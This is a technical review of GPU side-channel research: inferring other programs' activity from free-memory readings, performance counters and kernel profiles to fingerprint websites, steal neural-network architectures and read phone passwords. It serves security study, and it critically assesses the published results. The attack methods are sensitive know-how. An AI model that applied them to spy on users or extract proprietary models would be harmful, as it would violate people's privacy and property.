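Loading a model causes a much larger change. Eight billion weights of two bytes each take up 16 GB, so a spy that tracks free memory during loading can estimate the number of weights, but it can infer little about the architecture from the total.

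### How programs hide the growth

Many programs don't request memory from the driver each time they need it. Driver calls take time, so libraries keep freed memory and reuse it, though the driver still counts it as used. PyTorch does this with a caching allocator, which, according to *Source code for torch.cuda.memory*, manages small and large requests in separate pools. If a request to CUDA for more memory fails, the allocator empties its cache and tries again. CUDA also offers memory pools, which NVIDIA's *Stream-Ordered Memory Allocator* describes as collections of addresses and physical memory managed under rules the program can set.

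Caching by the allocator changes what a spy can see. Suppose the example model processes four prompts in a row and finishes with each prompt's cache before the next prompt begins. The table shows how much free memory falls with each prompt, assuming a caching allocator can combine the memory it has kept with new memory.

| Prompt length | KV cache | Fall without caching | Fall with caching | Fall if the program reserved enough memory at the start |
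|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 125 MiB | 126 MiB | 126 MiB | none |
| 400 tokens | 50 MiB | 50 MiB | none | none |
| 1,500 tokens | 187.5 MiB | 188 MiB | 62 MiB | none |
| 700 tokens | 87.5 MiB | 88 MiB | none | none |

Without caching, the spy can estimate all four prompt lengths. With caching, it sees free memory fall only when a prompt needs more memory than any before it, so it can estimate the lengths of the first and third prompts but sees no change for the second and fourth. An allocator that needs one unbroken block might take another 188 MiB for the third prompt instead of 62 MiB, and the fourth would still cause no change. The longer a program runs, the less often a prompt needs more memory than all earlier ones. If the GPU runs short and the allocator empties its cache, the spy sees free memory rise, but the amount released depends on everything the program has done before.

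A program that reserves its memory in advance hides even the record lengths. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, does this by default, according to an answer in *Jetson Nano most GPU memory is not available*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. Software that serves a language model can do the same for its KV cache. If it reserves 50 GiB at the start, it can store 409,600 tokens for the example model and assign parts of this memory to conversations without further requests to the driver. The spy then sees only one large allocation when the server starts and one release when it stops.

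Reserving memory in advance affects only the free-memory reading. The GPU still writes 128 KiB of keys and values for every token, and counters of memory writes record that traffic. A developer may also turn reservation off so that several programs can fit on one GPU, and one of those programs could belong to a spy.

### What the call returns on current systems

The attack works only if the free-memory figure includes other programs' allocations, as it does on Linux. PyTorch describes the figure as global, and NVIDIA's *CUDA for Tegra* warns that this figure can change when another program allocates memory.

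A test in a forum thread shows that one program's allocation can reduce the free memory reported to another, despite the thread's title, *cudaMemGetInfo no longer returns free memory for full system*. A contributor started two copies of a program on a Tesla P100, a data-centre GPU, one shortly after the other. Each copy allocated 1 GiB. The free memory reported to the first copy fell by exactly 1 GiB after its own allocation, then by another 1,305 MiB while it waited. The second copy's allocation accounts for 1,024 MiB of the second drop. The other 281 MiB were probably the second copy's CUDA context, the working memory a program needs before it can use CUDA.

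A spy can therefore notice when another CUDA program starts, even if that program reserves or caches the rest of its memory. If the spy queries free memory through CUDA, it needs a context too. In *Why do cudaMemGetInfo also occupies a lot of GPU memory?*, a user found that the query took about 213 MB. A constant amount doesn't interfere with the measurement, but it could draw an administrator's attention.

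NVML, the management library, reports how much GPU memory is in use. According to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, this figure on Linux is the sum of the memory allocated by all active channels, the paths through which programs send work to the GPU. Another query lists the CUDA programs running on the GPU and the memory each uses. A spy that is allowed to use this query does not have to guess which program caused a change. The list leaves out graphics programs, so a browser that only draws web pages would not appear in it.

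Free-memory readings are harder to interpret on Windows because its usual driver model, WDDM, manages GPU memory itself and can let programs allocate more memory than the card has. In *cudaMemGetInfo Vs nvmlDeviceGetMemoryInfo*, a user had two identical cards, one of them driving the display, and CUDA reported the same free memory for both. NVML correctly showed less free memory on the card with the display. A user in *CudaMemGetInfo() not reporting the actual gpu memory stats* also judged NVML and the OpenGL query more reliable than the CUDA call. So if an attack through CUDA fails on Windows, NVML and the OpenGL query may still leak information.

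Changes in free memory reveal less on integrated GPUs, which use the computer's main memory. On NVIDIA's Tegra chips, the CUDA call does return a figure, although Naghibijouybari and colleagues wrote in 2019 that integrated systems have no call for tracking GPU memory. But the CPU uses the same memory, so a spy would also see changes unrelated to the GPU. According to NVIDIA, the figure also leaves out memory that the CPU could free by moving data to disk. On some of these chips, NVML doesn't support the query.

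On some larger machines, the operating system manages the GPU's memory together with the computer's main memory. NVIDIA warns that the operating system on these machines typically keeps memory pages in use after a program has ended, and that it may use GPU memory for other purposes when main memory runs short. A spy could therefore fail to see the victim release memory, or mistake the operating system's activity for the victim's.

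On a GPU divided with MIG, NVML reports the whole device's memory use only to privileged callers. Other programs can query the figure for a single instance. This keeps an unprivileged spy from using the device-wide total to watch a victim in another instance, but two programs in the same instance still allocate from the same memory.

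## What do performance counters reveal about another program's work?

A program that reserves its GPU memory in advance hides its later work from a spy that watches free memory, but performance counters still record the program's use of caches and arithmetic units. On NVIDIA GPUs in 2018, a spy could read only the counts for its own kernels and had to infer the victim's work from how it changed those counts. On many Android phones in 2022, an ordinary app could read counts for the whole GPU, and researchers used them to work out which keys a user had pressed.

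### How a victim disturbs the spy's counts

Each multiprocessor on the GeForce GTX 745, the card in the 2018 study, has a 12 KB cache for textures, the images the GPU draws onto shapes. The cache has four sets of 24 lines, and each line holds 128 bytes. A spy can fill all 96 lines with its own data and later read the data back. If no other program has used the cache in the meantime, every read is a hit. If a victim has loaded five lines into one set, they have displaced five of the spy's, and the spy's counter shows at least five misses. It may show more, because each line the spy fetches back can displace another that it hasn't read yet.

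A miss also raises other counts. The multiprocessor requests the missing data from the L2 cache, which adds to the number of L2 requests. If the data are no longer there either, L2 misses and reads from device memory increase too. The warp that needs the data has to wait, so the GPU also counts a stalled instruction. These counts help the spy narrow down what the victim did. If the spy's L2 requests rise but its L2 misses don't, the victim has probably displaced data on the multiprocessor without using much of the L2 cache.

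Contention for arithmetic units also raises the stall counts. In each clock cycle, the multiprocessor's schedulers send the next instructions to free units. If the victim's warps are using the units the spy needs, the spy's instructions wait.

A spy program can detect contention only for hardware that it also uses. Naghibijouybari and colleagues therefore placed at least one of the spy's thread blocks on every multiprocessor and had some of its warps use the caches while others used device memory or arithmetic units.

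The spy gets one total per counter for each kernel, so it can't tell which cache set the victim used. It has to look at how the totals change from one kernel to the next. Suppose the spy runs 100 kernels that each cause 1,000 cache misses when the GPU is otherwise idle.

| Victim's activity | Average misses per kernel | Standard deviation | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 extra misses in 10 kernels | 1,040 | 120 | 2.67 |
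| 400 extra misses in 20 kernels | 1,080 | 160 | 1.50 |
| 800 extra misses in 10 kernels | 1,080 | 240 | 2.67 |

A victim that works for twice as long produces the same average counter reading as one that disturbs the cache twice as much. The standard deviation and skew of the readings differ between the two, so the spy records a series of readings rather than one total for the whole run.

### Estimating the size of a network's input layer

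Naghibijouybari and colleagues tried this method on a program that trains a small neural network. The program, from the Rodinia benchmark collection, uses back-propagation, the standard way to work out how to adjust a network's weights. They varied the input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons and recorded ten runs at each size. The spy and the victim ran at the same time under MPS.

Doubling the size of the input layer doubles the number of weights between it and the next layer, all of which the GPU has to read and update. The spy ran a series of short kernels that covered a complete run of the victim, and the researchers collected counter readings across 100 of these kernels.

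The most useful counters recorded device memory reads and writes, L2 misses, stalled instructions and each multiprocessor's cache throughput. The classifiers relied mainly on the standard deviation, skew and kurtosis of the readings. Kurtosis is high when a few extreme readings account for much of the variation. The average was among the top statistics only for memory writes.

The best classifier, which compared each run with the three most similar recordings, reached 88.6% precision, 86.3% recall and an F-measure of 86.6%. The other two classifiers that the researchers tried had average recalls of 80.0% and 85.0%. With ten runs per size, the three recalls would fit 69, 64 and 68 correct answers out of 80, which suggests that there were eight sizes and that random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

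The experiment by Naghibijouybari and colleagues supports a much narrower claim than their introduction, which says that a spy can reconstruct the internal structure of a neural network with high accuracy. The attacker already knew which program the victim was running, had recordings for every possible size of the network, and had to identify only which size was in use. If there were eight sizes, each was on average about 2.7 times as large as the one below it. Designers of real networks often choose between sizes that are much closer together, such as 4,096 and 5,120.

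To recover a modern model, an attacker would have to infer much more, including the number of layers and the type and several dimensions of each layer. Even if a network had 32 layers and the attacker needed just one size for each, a method that is right 86.3% of the time would get all 32 right in about 0.9% of attempts, assuming the errors are independent. Language models usually repeat one design from layer to layer, which would help an attacker who knew this. But the 2018 experiment didn't test whether a spy could tell where one layer ends and the next begins.

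### Recognising websites from the spy's cache misses

The other counter attack in the study used a CUDA program to spy on a browser. The program requires CUDA to be installed on the computer, but it needs only an ordinary user's permissions. Its kernels were short enough to alternate with the drawing of the page. Each frame displaced some of the program's data, and the next kernel's counters recorded the effect.

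Naghibijouybari and colleagues kept the kernels short by assigning each warp a different set of the texture cache, so the spy checked all sets in parallel. They launched as many kernels as would fit into the average time a website took to appear. As in the free-memory attack, they recorded the front pages of 200 popular websites ten times each.

They started with the counters for L2 and device memory, since the GPU fetches a page's textures through both. They ranked the statistics by information gain, which measures how much each one reduces uncertainty about which website was loaded, and kept the best 22. Memory reads, L2 requests and L2 misses were the most useful, especially the slope of each series, which shows whether activity rose or fell as the page loaded.

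A random forest identified the websites from the counters with 93.0% precision and 92.7% recall, slightly better than the 90.4% and 90.0% it achieved with free memory. Under Chrome's default settings, in which the CPU computes the pixels of most pages, precision was still about 91% with the counters but fell to 59% with free memory.

Naghibijouybari and colleagues explain that the GPU still has to fetch the finished images from memory and combine them on the screen, and that this traffic disturbs the spy's cache. This explains why there is a signal under the default settings, but it doesn't fully explain why the signal still differs so much from page to page, since Chrome then delivers the page in tiles of equal size. Differences in how many tiles a page has and when Chrome redraws them may be responsible.

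### Following a network layer by layer

The input-layer attack requires MPS, but separate CUDA programs on a server normally take turns. Wei and colleagues showed in *Leaky DNN* (2020) that a spy can also use this arrangement. According to Wang and Oswald, programs in different virtual machines share a GPU in short time slices, and the spy reads the overhead of switching between them from performance counters.

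When execution passes from the victim to the spy, which is called a context switch, the caches hold data that the victim has just used, so the spy's first reads miss and its instructions stall until data arrives from memory. The size of this slowdown depends on what the victim did. A layer that reads 20 MB of weights through a 4 MB cache can displace everything the spy had stored there, while an activation function, a simple operation applied to each output separately, may touch only 100 KB and displace very little.

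However, the penalty is the same for any two layers that each displace the spy's whole cache, because both cause the same number of misses, even if one reads five times as much data as the other. The larger layer takes longer and may need more turns, so a series of readings can still separate them. According to *Time Will Tell* (2024), a paper on timing attacks against language models, Wei and colleagues inferred the operations and hyperparameters from differences in execution time. Hyperparameters are settings the designer chooses before training, such as the number of neurons in a layer.

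Wei and colleagues used long short-term memory (LSTM) networks to turn the readings into a list of operations. An LSTM processes a series one step at a time and carries information forward from earlier steps, so it can use the order of the readings. For instance, if a reading fits either an activation function or a small fully connected layer, the reading before it may show which one it is, because some operations commonly follow others.

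The profiler returned readings too slowly for this purpose, so the spy launched extra kernels to reduce the victim's share of the GPU's time. Suppose the profiler returns a reading every 10 milliseconds and a layer needs 5 milliseconds of work. If the spy and the victim share the GPU equally, the layer takes 10 milliseconds and the spy gets one reading. If the extra kernels reduce the victim's share to one eighth, the layer takes 40 milliseconds and the spy gets four readings. The victim's owner might notice the slowdown, which limits how much the spy can slow the program.

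According to *Time Will Tell*, the attack targets training rather than the use of a finished network because training lasts longer and repeats the same sequence of layers for every batch of examples. The attacker can therefore compare many readings of the same layer and choose the LSTM networks' most common answer. If each answer is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five answers is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98%. Voting doesn't correct an error that recurs in every repetition, as can happen when two types of layer always produce the same reading.

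This attack can in principle recover more than the input-layer attack, because it builds the architecture from its parts. A classifier that labels complete networks can identify only those on its list, while one that distinguishes ten operations can describe 10²⁰ sequences of 20 operations, although it can't recognise an operation missing from its training examples. The attack as Wei and colleagues designed it doesn't work against someone who trains a network on unshared GPUs and later runs it on shared ones, because the spy can't observe the training.

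Later surveys disagree about the source of the leak. Wang and Oswald attribute it to performance counters, while Mohammadi and colleagues write of delays during context switches and of traces that a program leaves in the registers. Counters and delays are compatible explanations, because cache misses both raise the counts and slow the spy down. The difference still matters for defence, because a spy that needs only a clock can continue after an administrator blocks the counters. Kim and colleagues say the earlier attacks on neural networks required privileged access to counters. They add that this research largely overlooked whether different training data would change the signal.

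### Reading key presses from a phone's GPU

On a phone, the counters can show much more directly what the victim is doing. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Eavesdropping User Credentials via GPU Side Channels on Smartphones*, attacked Android phones with Qualcomm's Adreno GPUs, which were in more than 40% of mobile devices in 2020. Their spy app asked for no special permission and ran in the background while the user typed a username and password.

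Qualcomm's extension to OpenGL ES, the graphics interface for mobile devices, also lets an app read performance counters. It returns only the counts that the app itself caused, like the counters in the 2018 study. Yang and colleagues used the extension to find the names and numbers of the counters, but read the values through the GPU's device file, an interface that programs open like a file and send requests to. Android has to let ordinary apps open this file because graphics libraries run inside each app's own process. By sending the right request to it, the researchers' app could read the counts for the whole GPU.

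The attack uses the small popup that shows the pressed letter above an on-screen keyboard. Android draws the screen in layers from back to front, and the popup covers part of the keyboard underneath. The GPU therefore draws some pixels more than once, which developers call overdraw. The shape of the letter affects how much of the lower layers it covers and how many pixels the GPU produces. Yang and colleagues selected eleven counters in three groups:

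- four counters from an early stage that discards hidden parts of the image, including counts of tiles, the small rectangles into which the GPU divides the screen
- four from rasterisation, the step that converts shapes into pixels
- three that measure the use of the vertex cache, which stores the corner points of shapes

A key press changes the counts three times: when the popup appears, when the user releases the key and the character appears in the text box, and when the popup disappears. The attack uses only the first change. On a OnePlus 8 Pro with Google's keyboard, the letter w raised one counter by 1,637 and n raised it by 1,625. The difference is less than 1%, but Yang and colleagues found that repeated presses of a key always produced the same change. If two letters change one counter by similar amounts, the attacker can compare the other ten.

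These counts are steadier than those of a contention-based spy because they measure the victim's drawing directly and don't depend on what is in a cache or when the scheduler runs the spy. Phones also use the GPU almost entirely for graphics, and little else on the screen changes while a user types a password.

Some readings are still misleading. If the app reads a counter while the GPU is drawing the popup, the change is split across two readings, so a press of n might appear as 900 and then 725, neither of which matches a letter. The popup's animation sometimes produces the same change twice, so one press looks like two. A blinking cursor or a notification also changes the counts, and the user may delete a character or switch to another app. Yang and colleagues trained their classifiers to distinguish key presses from other changes on the screen, and found counter patterns that indicated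 deletions and switches between apps.

The attack correctly inferred more than 80% of usernames and passwords, including those with 16 characters. If errors are independent, an attacker must identify each character correctly about 98.6% of the time to get an entire 16-character password right 80% of the time. The 2018 keystroke attack measured only the timing of key presses and did not recover a password.

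The closed candidate set is realistic here because a keyboard has only a few dozen keys and an attacker can press all of them in advance. But the popups look different on different phones, so Yang and colleagues needed a separate classifier for each combination of phone model, screen resolution and keyboard. They collected the examples with simulated key presses and built the classifiers into the app, which first used the counters to recognise the phone and its settings, then chose the matching classifier.

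### How Google and Qualcomm responded

Yang and colleagues reported the attack to both companies. Google confirmed that it would release an Android security update later that year, according to a University of Pittsburgh press release (2022). The February 2023 Android security update fixed the vulnerability, CVE-2022-22075, according to the notes to the researchers' code (Yang, Chen and colleagues, *Initial implementation for paper*). The published code works only on Android 11 without recent security updates.

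The code no longer works, which shows that the update closed this route to the counters. This is weaker evidence that other routes are closed, such as a different request that returns related figures. Before the update, Yang and colleagues recommended that Android restrict device-wide counters to programs with a suitable role. They considered this more effective than turning off the popups, because other changes on the screen could still give an attacker useful information about the password.

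### What the attacker needs for each attack

The attacks differ in whose activity the counters describe, and in how much work the attacker must do beforehand.

| Target | Counts the spy reads | How the spy shares the GPU | Examples needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-layer size | Its own | At the same time, under MPS | Ten runs for each size |
| Website | Its own | In turns with the browser's frames | Ten loads of each of 200 pages |
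| Layers and hyperparameters (*Leaky DNN*) | Its own | In time slices | Training runs with known operations and hyperparameters |
| Keys on a phone | Device-wide | As a background app | Key presses for every phone model and configuration |

The phone attack depended on the fewest conditions in the victim's system. Many people install apps from unknown developers, and Yang and colleagues argued that their attack app could pass Google's app store checks because it made only legitimate system calls. On a server, an attacker must first get a program onto the same GPU as the chosen victim. Naghibijouybari and colleagues treated this as a separate problem and started both programs on one GPU themselves, so their accuracy figures apply only once an attacker's program shares the victim's GPU.

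The amount of preparation an attack needs also affects who is at risk. The phone attacker can reuse one set of recordings on every phone with the same model, screen resolution and keyboard. An attacker trying to learn the architecture of one company's neural network also has to prepare for that company's GPU and software, because the kernels depend on both.

### Evidence from newer GPUs

Naghibijouybari and colleagues confirmed the leaks on three NVIDIA GPUs, the Tesla K40, the GTX 745 and the Titan V, but published accuracies only for the GTX 745. The Titan V belongs to Volta, NVIDIA's newest generation at the time. NVIDIA later restricted access to the counters, so repeating the attacks today would require permissions that the original spy program didn't need.

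Larger caches would also change the measurements. A spy program has to fill the whole L2 cache to detect use of any part of it. With 128-byte lines, that means about 12,000 lines on the K40, which has a 1.5 MB cache, and about 410,000 on an H100, which has 50 MB. The spy could fill a smaller part, but would then detect only the victim's activity in that part.

Kim and colleagues attacked similar targets on newer NVIDIA GPUs (Turing, Ampere and Ada Lovelace) without using counters. Their spy program measures how long the victim's turns on the GPU last. It identified which of 200 websites was open in Chrome with 92.11% accuracy under default scheduling and 93.56% with MPS enabled. Top-three accuracy was about 97% in both cases. MPS lets CUDA programs run together, but a CUDA spy and a browser still take turns, which is consistent with the high accuracy under MPS.

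Kim and colleagues' work is good evidence that newer GPUs still leak which website a browser is displaying, but it doesn't show that the counter attacks would work on them. It also recovers less about a victim's network than *Leaky DNN*, in which Wei and colleagues inferred the layers and hyperparameters. Kim and colleagues only identified which of 20 known networks the victim was training.

Researchers also still study contention on particular parts of the GPU. *TEXAS*, a master's thesis (Motta, 2026), attacks shared NVIDIA GPUs with two spy kernels that use different parts of the hardware, one of them the texture pipeline. The 2018 website attack used textures for the same purpose.

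## Can a summary of GPU activity identify a model's architecture?

*Leaky DNN* used the order of its counter readings to tell a network's layers apart. An aggregate profile lists each kernel's call count and times but not the order of the calls. A classifier given such profiles still picked the right architecture out of 60 in every test. However, the attacker in the classifier study could see the names of the victim's kernels, which another user of the same GPU can't.

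### Reading layers from an ordered trace

*Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang et al., 2019) considers an attacker who owns a device containing the victim's model and attaches probes to the device. A probe on the bus between the CPU and GPU shows when each kernel starts and ends, and another on the memory bus shows the address of every read and write. The attack doesn't use the data itself, so encrypting the data wouldn't stop it. An attacker who recovers the architecture from one device also knows it for every other device with the same model.

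*DeepSniffer*, published by Hu, Liang and colleagues in 2020, describes each kernel by its running time, the amounts of data it reads and writes, the ratio of its input to its output, and how many kernels earlier its input was produced. Inferring layers from these figures is hard because one layer can run as several kernels. A convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image, can run as more than ten, and NVIDIA's library chooses among seven ways of computing it while the program runs. A typical network runs as 65 to 1,500 kernels. When Hu and colleagues classified each kernel by its own figures alone, they got about 30% wrong on average, and more than half wrong in deep networks.

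They improved on this with a technique from speech recognition. It finds a likely sequence of layers, much as a speech recogniser finds a likely sentence. For example, a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, usually comes soon after a convolution, but a fully connected layer rarely comes directly after one.

Hu and colleagues trained the recogniser on 80% of a set of 8,500 randomly generated networks and tested it on well-known designs. They counted the layers they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each answer, and divided by the true number of layers. This error rate was 1.7% for VGG19, a simple chain of layers, 6.8% for ResNet152, and 14.4% for NASNet-large, which has many branches. An error rate of 6.8% is equivalent to 34 mistakes in a sequence of 500 layers.

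The memory addresses also show how the layers connect. If a layer reads an address that an earlier layer wrote, the earlier layer feeds the later one. Hu and colleagues estimated sizes from the memory reads of ReLUs. Almost none of a ReLU's input is in the cache, so the amount it reads from memory is nearly the size of that input, which is also the previous layer's output. Several combinations of dimensions usually fit such a size, and the researchers chose among them at random.

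Even this approximate copy was useful for a further attack, in which the researchers made small changes to images so that the victim, a ResNet18, would give a particular wrong label. They worked out the changes on substitute models, then tested them on the victim. The attack succeeded 14.6% to 25.5% of the time with substitutes from other families, 43% with other members of the ResNet family and 75.9% with substitutes that had the recovered architectures.

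Hu and colleagues imitated a probe with the performance counters of a Tesla K40 instead of using a real one. Their results therefore show that the architecture can be recovered from the figures, but not that a real probe would produce figures as clean. The method tolerates some error. As the researchers raised the random errors in the figures from 5% to 30%, the average error rate for layers rose from 8% to 16%.

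### Losing the order but gaining the names

All three of DeepSniffer's steps need the order of the kernels. The recogniser uses each layer's neighbours to identify it, the connections are inferred from which layer wrote to an address first, and the sizes are carried from each ReLU to the layers beside it. An attacker with only totals can still compare them with the totals of known networks and choose the best match.

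*EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) used summaries of GPU activity to identify the architectures of 36 image-recognition models. *InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to 60 models in PyTorch and 30 in TensorFlow. It counts these as 90 architectures, although 24 appear in both frameworks. Matching works only for networks on the list of known architectures, but a correct match gives the exact architecture, including every dimension.

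Both attacks use nvprof, an older NVIDIA profiler, which the attacker starts together with the victim's program. Its aggregate mode lists every kernel by name. Compared with Hu and colleagues' probe, which showed no kernel names, the attacker in InferNet gains the names but loses the fine-grained trace. Anwar and colleagues argue that their result challenges the assumption that architecture inference needs fine-grained traces, but it does so only for an attacker who has the kernel names.

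Nvprof can also record kernels in order, so researchers could directly measure how much the order adds by running the same classifier on the same recordings with and without it. Anwar and colleagues instead compare their accuracy with scores from papers that used other signals, such as cache timing and electromagnetic traces.

### What a kernel's name reveals

A framework such as PyTorch passes each layer to one of NVIDIA's libraries, which has several versions of most operations and picks one that suits the layer's type and size. One kernel in the profiles is named `volta_sgemm_128x64_tn`. Here "sgemm" means multiplying matrices of 32-bit numbers, and 128x64 is the size of the blocks into which the kernel divides the result. Convolutions with 3×3 and 5×5 grids can also run as different kernels.

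Anwar and colleagues published parts of two profiles, one of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition model with about 6 million weights, and one of RoBERTa, a text-processing model with about 355 million. Each profile covers ten inferences on a Tesla T4, each a single run of the trained model on one input.

| Model | Kernel or copy | Share of GPU time | Calls | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
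| GoogLeNet | Convolution by the Winograd method | 31.87% | 190 | 73 µs |
| GoogLeNet | Matrix multiplication, 32×32 blocks | 14.43% | 190 | 33 µs |
| GoogLeNet | Copies from main memory to the GPU | 8.87% | 354 | 11 µs |
| RoBERTa | Copies from main memory to the GPU | 49.92% | 302 | 947 µs |
| RoBERTa | Matrix multiplication, 128×64 blocks | 29.67% | 720 | 236 µs |
| RoBERTa | Matrix multiplication, 128×128 blocks | 15.11% | 240 | 361 µs |

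The number of kernel calls can reveal a network's depth even if their order is unknown. RoBERTa made 72 calls to one multiplication kernel and 24 to the other per inference. This version of RoBERTa has 24 layers, so the counts are consistent with three calls to the first kernel and one to the second per layer.

The time spent copying data gives a rough idea of how many weights a model has, because a program has to copy the weights to the GPU before it can use them. Copying took about 74 times as long for RoBERTa as for GoogLeNet, and RoBERTa has about 59 times as many weights.

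Models from the same family can also use different kernels. GoogLeNet is the first version of the Inception design. The third version spent 39.36% of its time on a kernel that computes convolutions with Fourier transforms and 22.24% on one that multiplies a matrix by a vector.

A kernel's name narrows down the type and size of a layer, and the number and length of the calls narrow them further. Anwar and colleagues overstate this when they write that each unique combination of layer type and size maps to a specific kernel. If RoBERTa's layers use one kernel for three of their multiplications, layers of different sizes probably share that kernel. Hu and colleagues also saw the choice of kernel vary over time within one model.

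### How the classifier learns

Anwar and colleagues recorded 20 profiles of each model, each covering ten inferences on an input of zeros. The model processed one input at a time, because an attacker wouldn't know how many inputs the victim normally processes together. A full profile includes data on about 15 kernels, about 30 kinds of CUDA call, and system measurements such as clock speed, temperature and power.

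Most models never run most of the kernels found across the collection, which leaves gaps in their profiles. The researchers filled each gap with the average value from the other profiles and added a column that records whether the kernel was present. This gave each profile 849 features. They trained seven classifiers on 75% of the profiles and tested them on the rest. For a model with 20 profiles, that means 15 for training and 5 for testing.

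The main test covered the 60 PyTorch models, of which 56 process images and four process text. Random guessing would be right 1.7% of the time. The table gives the test accuracy of three classifiers. The nearest-neighbour classifier finds the most similar recordings, and naive Bayes treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence.

| Features | Random forest | Nearest neighbours | Naive Bayes |
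|---|---|---|---|
| All 849 | 100% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| 447 about GPU kernels | 100% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| 375 about calls to CUDA | 100% | 66.4% | 99.6% |
| 27 about clocks, temperature, power and the like | 61.3% | 47.3% | 43.6% |
| 68 showing only which items were present | 52.4% | 55.5% | 52.0% |

Knowing only which items were present in a profile, without any times or counts, identified the architecture for about half of the profiles. Removing the kernel features related to memory, such as copies, lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point for every classifier except AdaBoost, which reached only 41.8% even with all the features.

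The random forest, nearest neighbours and naive Bayes also came close to 100% with just three features. Two are the total and average time of the 128×64 multiplication kernel. Dividing the total by the average gives the number of calls. The third is the total time of a kernel that adds up partial results, which Anwar and colleagues associate with convolutions.

The best features depend on the set-up, so an attacker can't simply reuse the list from one study on another system. The 2023 study used a different GPU and an older version of PyTorch, and its top three features were the total time of a comparison kernel, the average time of batch normalisation (which rescales a layer's output), and the total time of a convolution kernel.

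### Retrained and pruned models

A company that starts from a public model usually retrains it for its own task. To imitate this, Anwar and colleagues trained the classifiers on models that sort images into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, then tested the classifiers on the same 56 designs retrained for CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. Retraining changed the weights and the size of the last layer.

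With the best 25 kernel features, the random forest, nearest neighbours and naive Bayes classifiers all reached 100% accuracy. With all 450 features that Anwar and colleagues used in this test, the random forest stayed at 100%, but nearest neighbours fell to 85.9% and naive Bayes to 63.5%. Many of the extra features probably reflect details that change when a model is retrained. An attacker using nearest neighbours or naive Bayes therefore does better with a few well-chosen features than with all 450.

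This test is the most convincing because the victim models differ from those in the training recordings. The result also makes sense because the totals reflect the amount of work, which doesn't depend on the values of the weights.

The test on pruned models adds less. Pruning makes a network smaller by removing its least important weights, and Anwar and colleagues removed half the weights. The random forest and naive Bayes again reached 100%. But O'Brien Weiss and colleagues had expected this in 2023, because PyTorch treats pruned weights as zeros and still multiplies by them. Removing whole rows or columns of weights would be a harder test, because it would make the matrices smaller and could change which kernels run.

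### On another GPU or framework

The classifier's accuracy falls when the attacker's recordings come from a different system. Anwar and colleagues used two NVIDIA Turing GPUs, the Tesla T4 and the Quadro RTX 8000. They trained the classifier on ImageNet models running on one GPU and tested it on CIFAR-10 models running on the other. A separate test used 24 image models that exist in both PyTorch and TensorFlow. The table also shows how often the classifier named the right family, such as ResNet, even if it chose the wrong member.

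| Trained on → tested on | Naive Bayes, exact model | Naive Bayes, family | Random forest, exact model | Random forest, family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadro → Tesla | 71.4% | 96.7% | 42.5% | 81.4% |
| Tesla → Quadro | 74.6% | 96.3% | 45.3% | 59.7% |
| PyTorch → TensorFlow | 58.2% | 80.0% | 51.6% | 91.0% |
| TensorFlow → PyTorch | 64.1% | 78.3% | 41.1% | 66.9% |

The two GPUs run largely the same kernels, but at different speeds. PyTorch and TensorFlow use mostly different kernels for the same network, which explains why changing the framework lowers naive Bayes's accuracy more than changing the GPU does.

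An attacker might not achieve even the naive Bayes figures. On the original GPU, naive Bayes and the random forest both reached 100% accuracy with the same 25 features, so an attacker would have no reason, from their own recordings, to prefer naive Bayes. An attacker who chose the random forest would be right less than half the time on the other GPU.

Some of the smaller differences are also unreliable. Anwar and colleagues report that the 74.6% accuracy was for the top guess, but that the right model was among the top five guesses 74.1% of the time. Top-five accuracy can't be lower than top-one accuracy for the same guesses, so either the two figures come from separate trials or one is wrong.

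Knowing only a model's family can still help an attacker fool it with altered images. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, using substitute models from the right family to make the images raised their success rate from at most 25.5% to 43%. The exact dimensions matter less for this attack than for copying the model.

Training on PyTorch and TensorFlow profiles together restored the accuracy. The random forest and naive Bayes reached 100%, and nearest neighbours 96.5%. This shows that an attacker can cover each framework by recording profiles from it in advance, but not that the classifiers can handle a framework they haven't seen. One profile per model was enough for five of the seven classifiers. At 45 to 120 seconds per profile, recording 60 models once takes between 45 minutes and two hours.

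### An attacker who holds the program

The attacker in both studies has the victim's model as an executable file and runs it under a profiler. This fits a customer who has bought a protected model, but not a user of an online service, who never has the file, or a tenant on a shared GPU.

O'Brien Weiss and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nvprof requires administrator rights, and pointed out that people have these rights on their own machines. Anwar and colleagues assume only an ordinary user's rights. NVIDIA has restricted profiling, but they reply that not all cloud platforms enforce the restriction. They say some platforms still offer old versions of CUDA with the old profiler, and a user may be able to run old tools inside a container. Someone without administrator rights could then profile a program, but would still have to be able to run the victim's program.

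O'Brien Weiss and colleagues describe another method in the same paper for an attacker who has the file. If the program loads PyTorch as a separate library, the attacker can replace it with a version that behaves identically but switches on PyTorch's own profiler. The resulting trace is detailed enough to generate code for the architecture, and the network doesn't have to be on any list. The aggregate profile is most useful where this replacement fails, for instance because the program has its own copy of the library built in. It also withstands defences that shuffle the order of kernels. Anwar and colleagues suggest several defences that might work against it, but didn't test them.

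Of the features in InferNet, the system measurements are closest to what another user of the same GPU might read, because clock speed, temperature and power describe the whole card. The random forest's 61.3% accuracy is far above chance. But it scored 100% on its training profiles, and Anwar and colleagues suspect that the system measurements partly reflect the recording conditions.

The temperatures in the two published profiles support this suspicion. The GPU stayed between 51 and 52°C during GoogLeNet's run and between 61 and 63°C during RoBERTa's. Neither run warmed the GPU by more than two degrees, so most of the ten-degree gap already existed when RoBERTa's run began. It must come from earlier activity on the GPU, possibly previous recordings of RoBERTa. A classifier can use such a gap to recognise a recording session without learning anything about the model.

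### Testing on repeats of the same run

The same problem affects the main result to a lesser degree. The training and test profiles come from repeated runs of the same program with the same input, GPU and software. Anwar and colleagues note that repeated runs often give identical profiles. If a test profile is almost a copy of one in the training set, the classifier only has to match the two. The 100% result therefore shows that 60 models leave 60 different profiles on one system, which is useful to know, but it is weak evidence about a victim on a different system.

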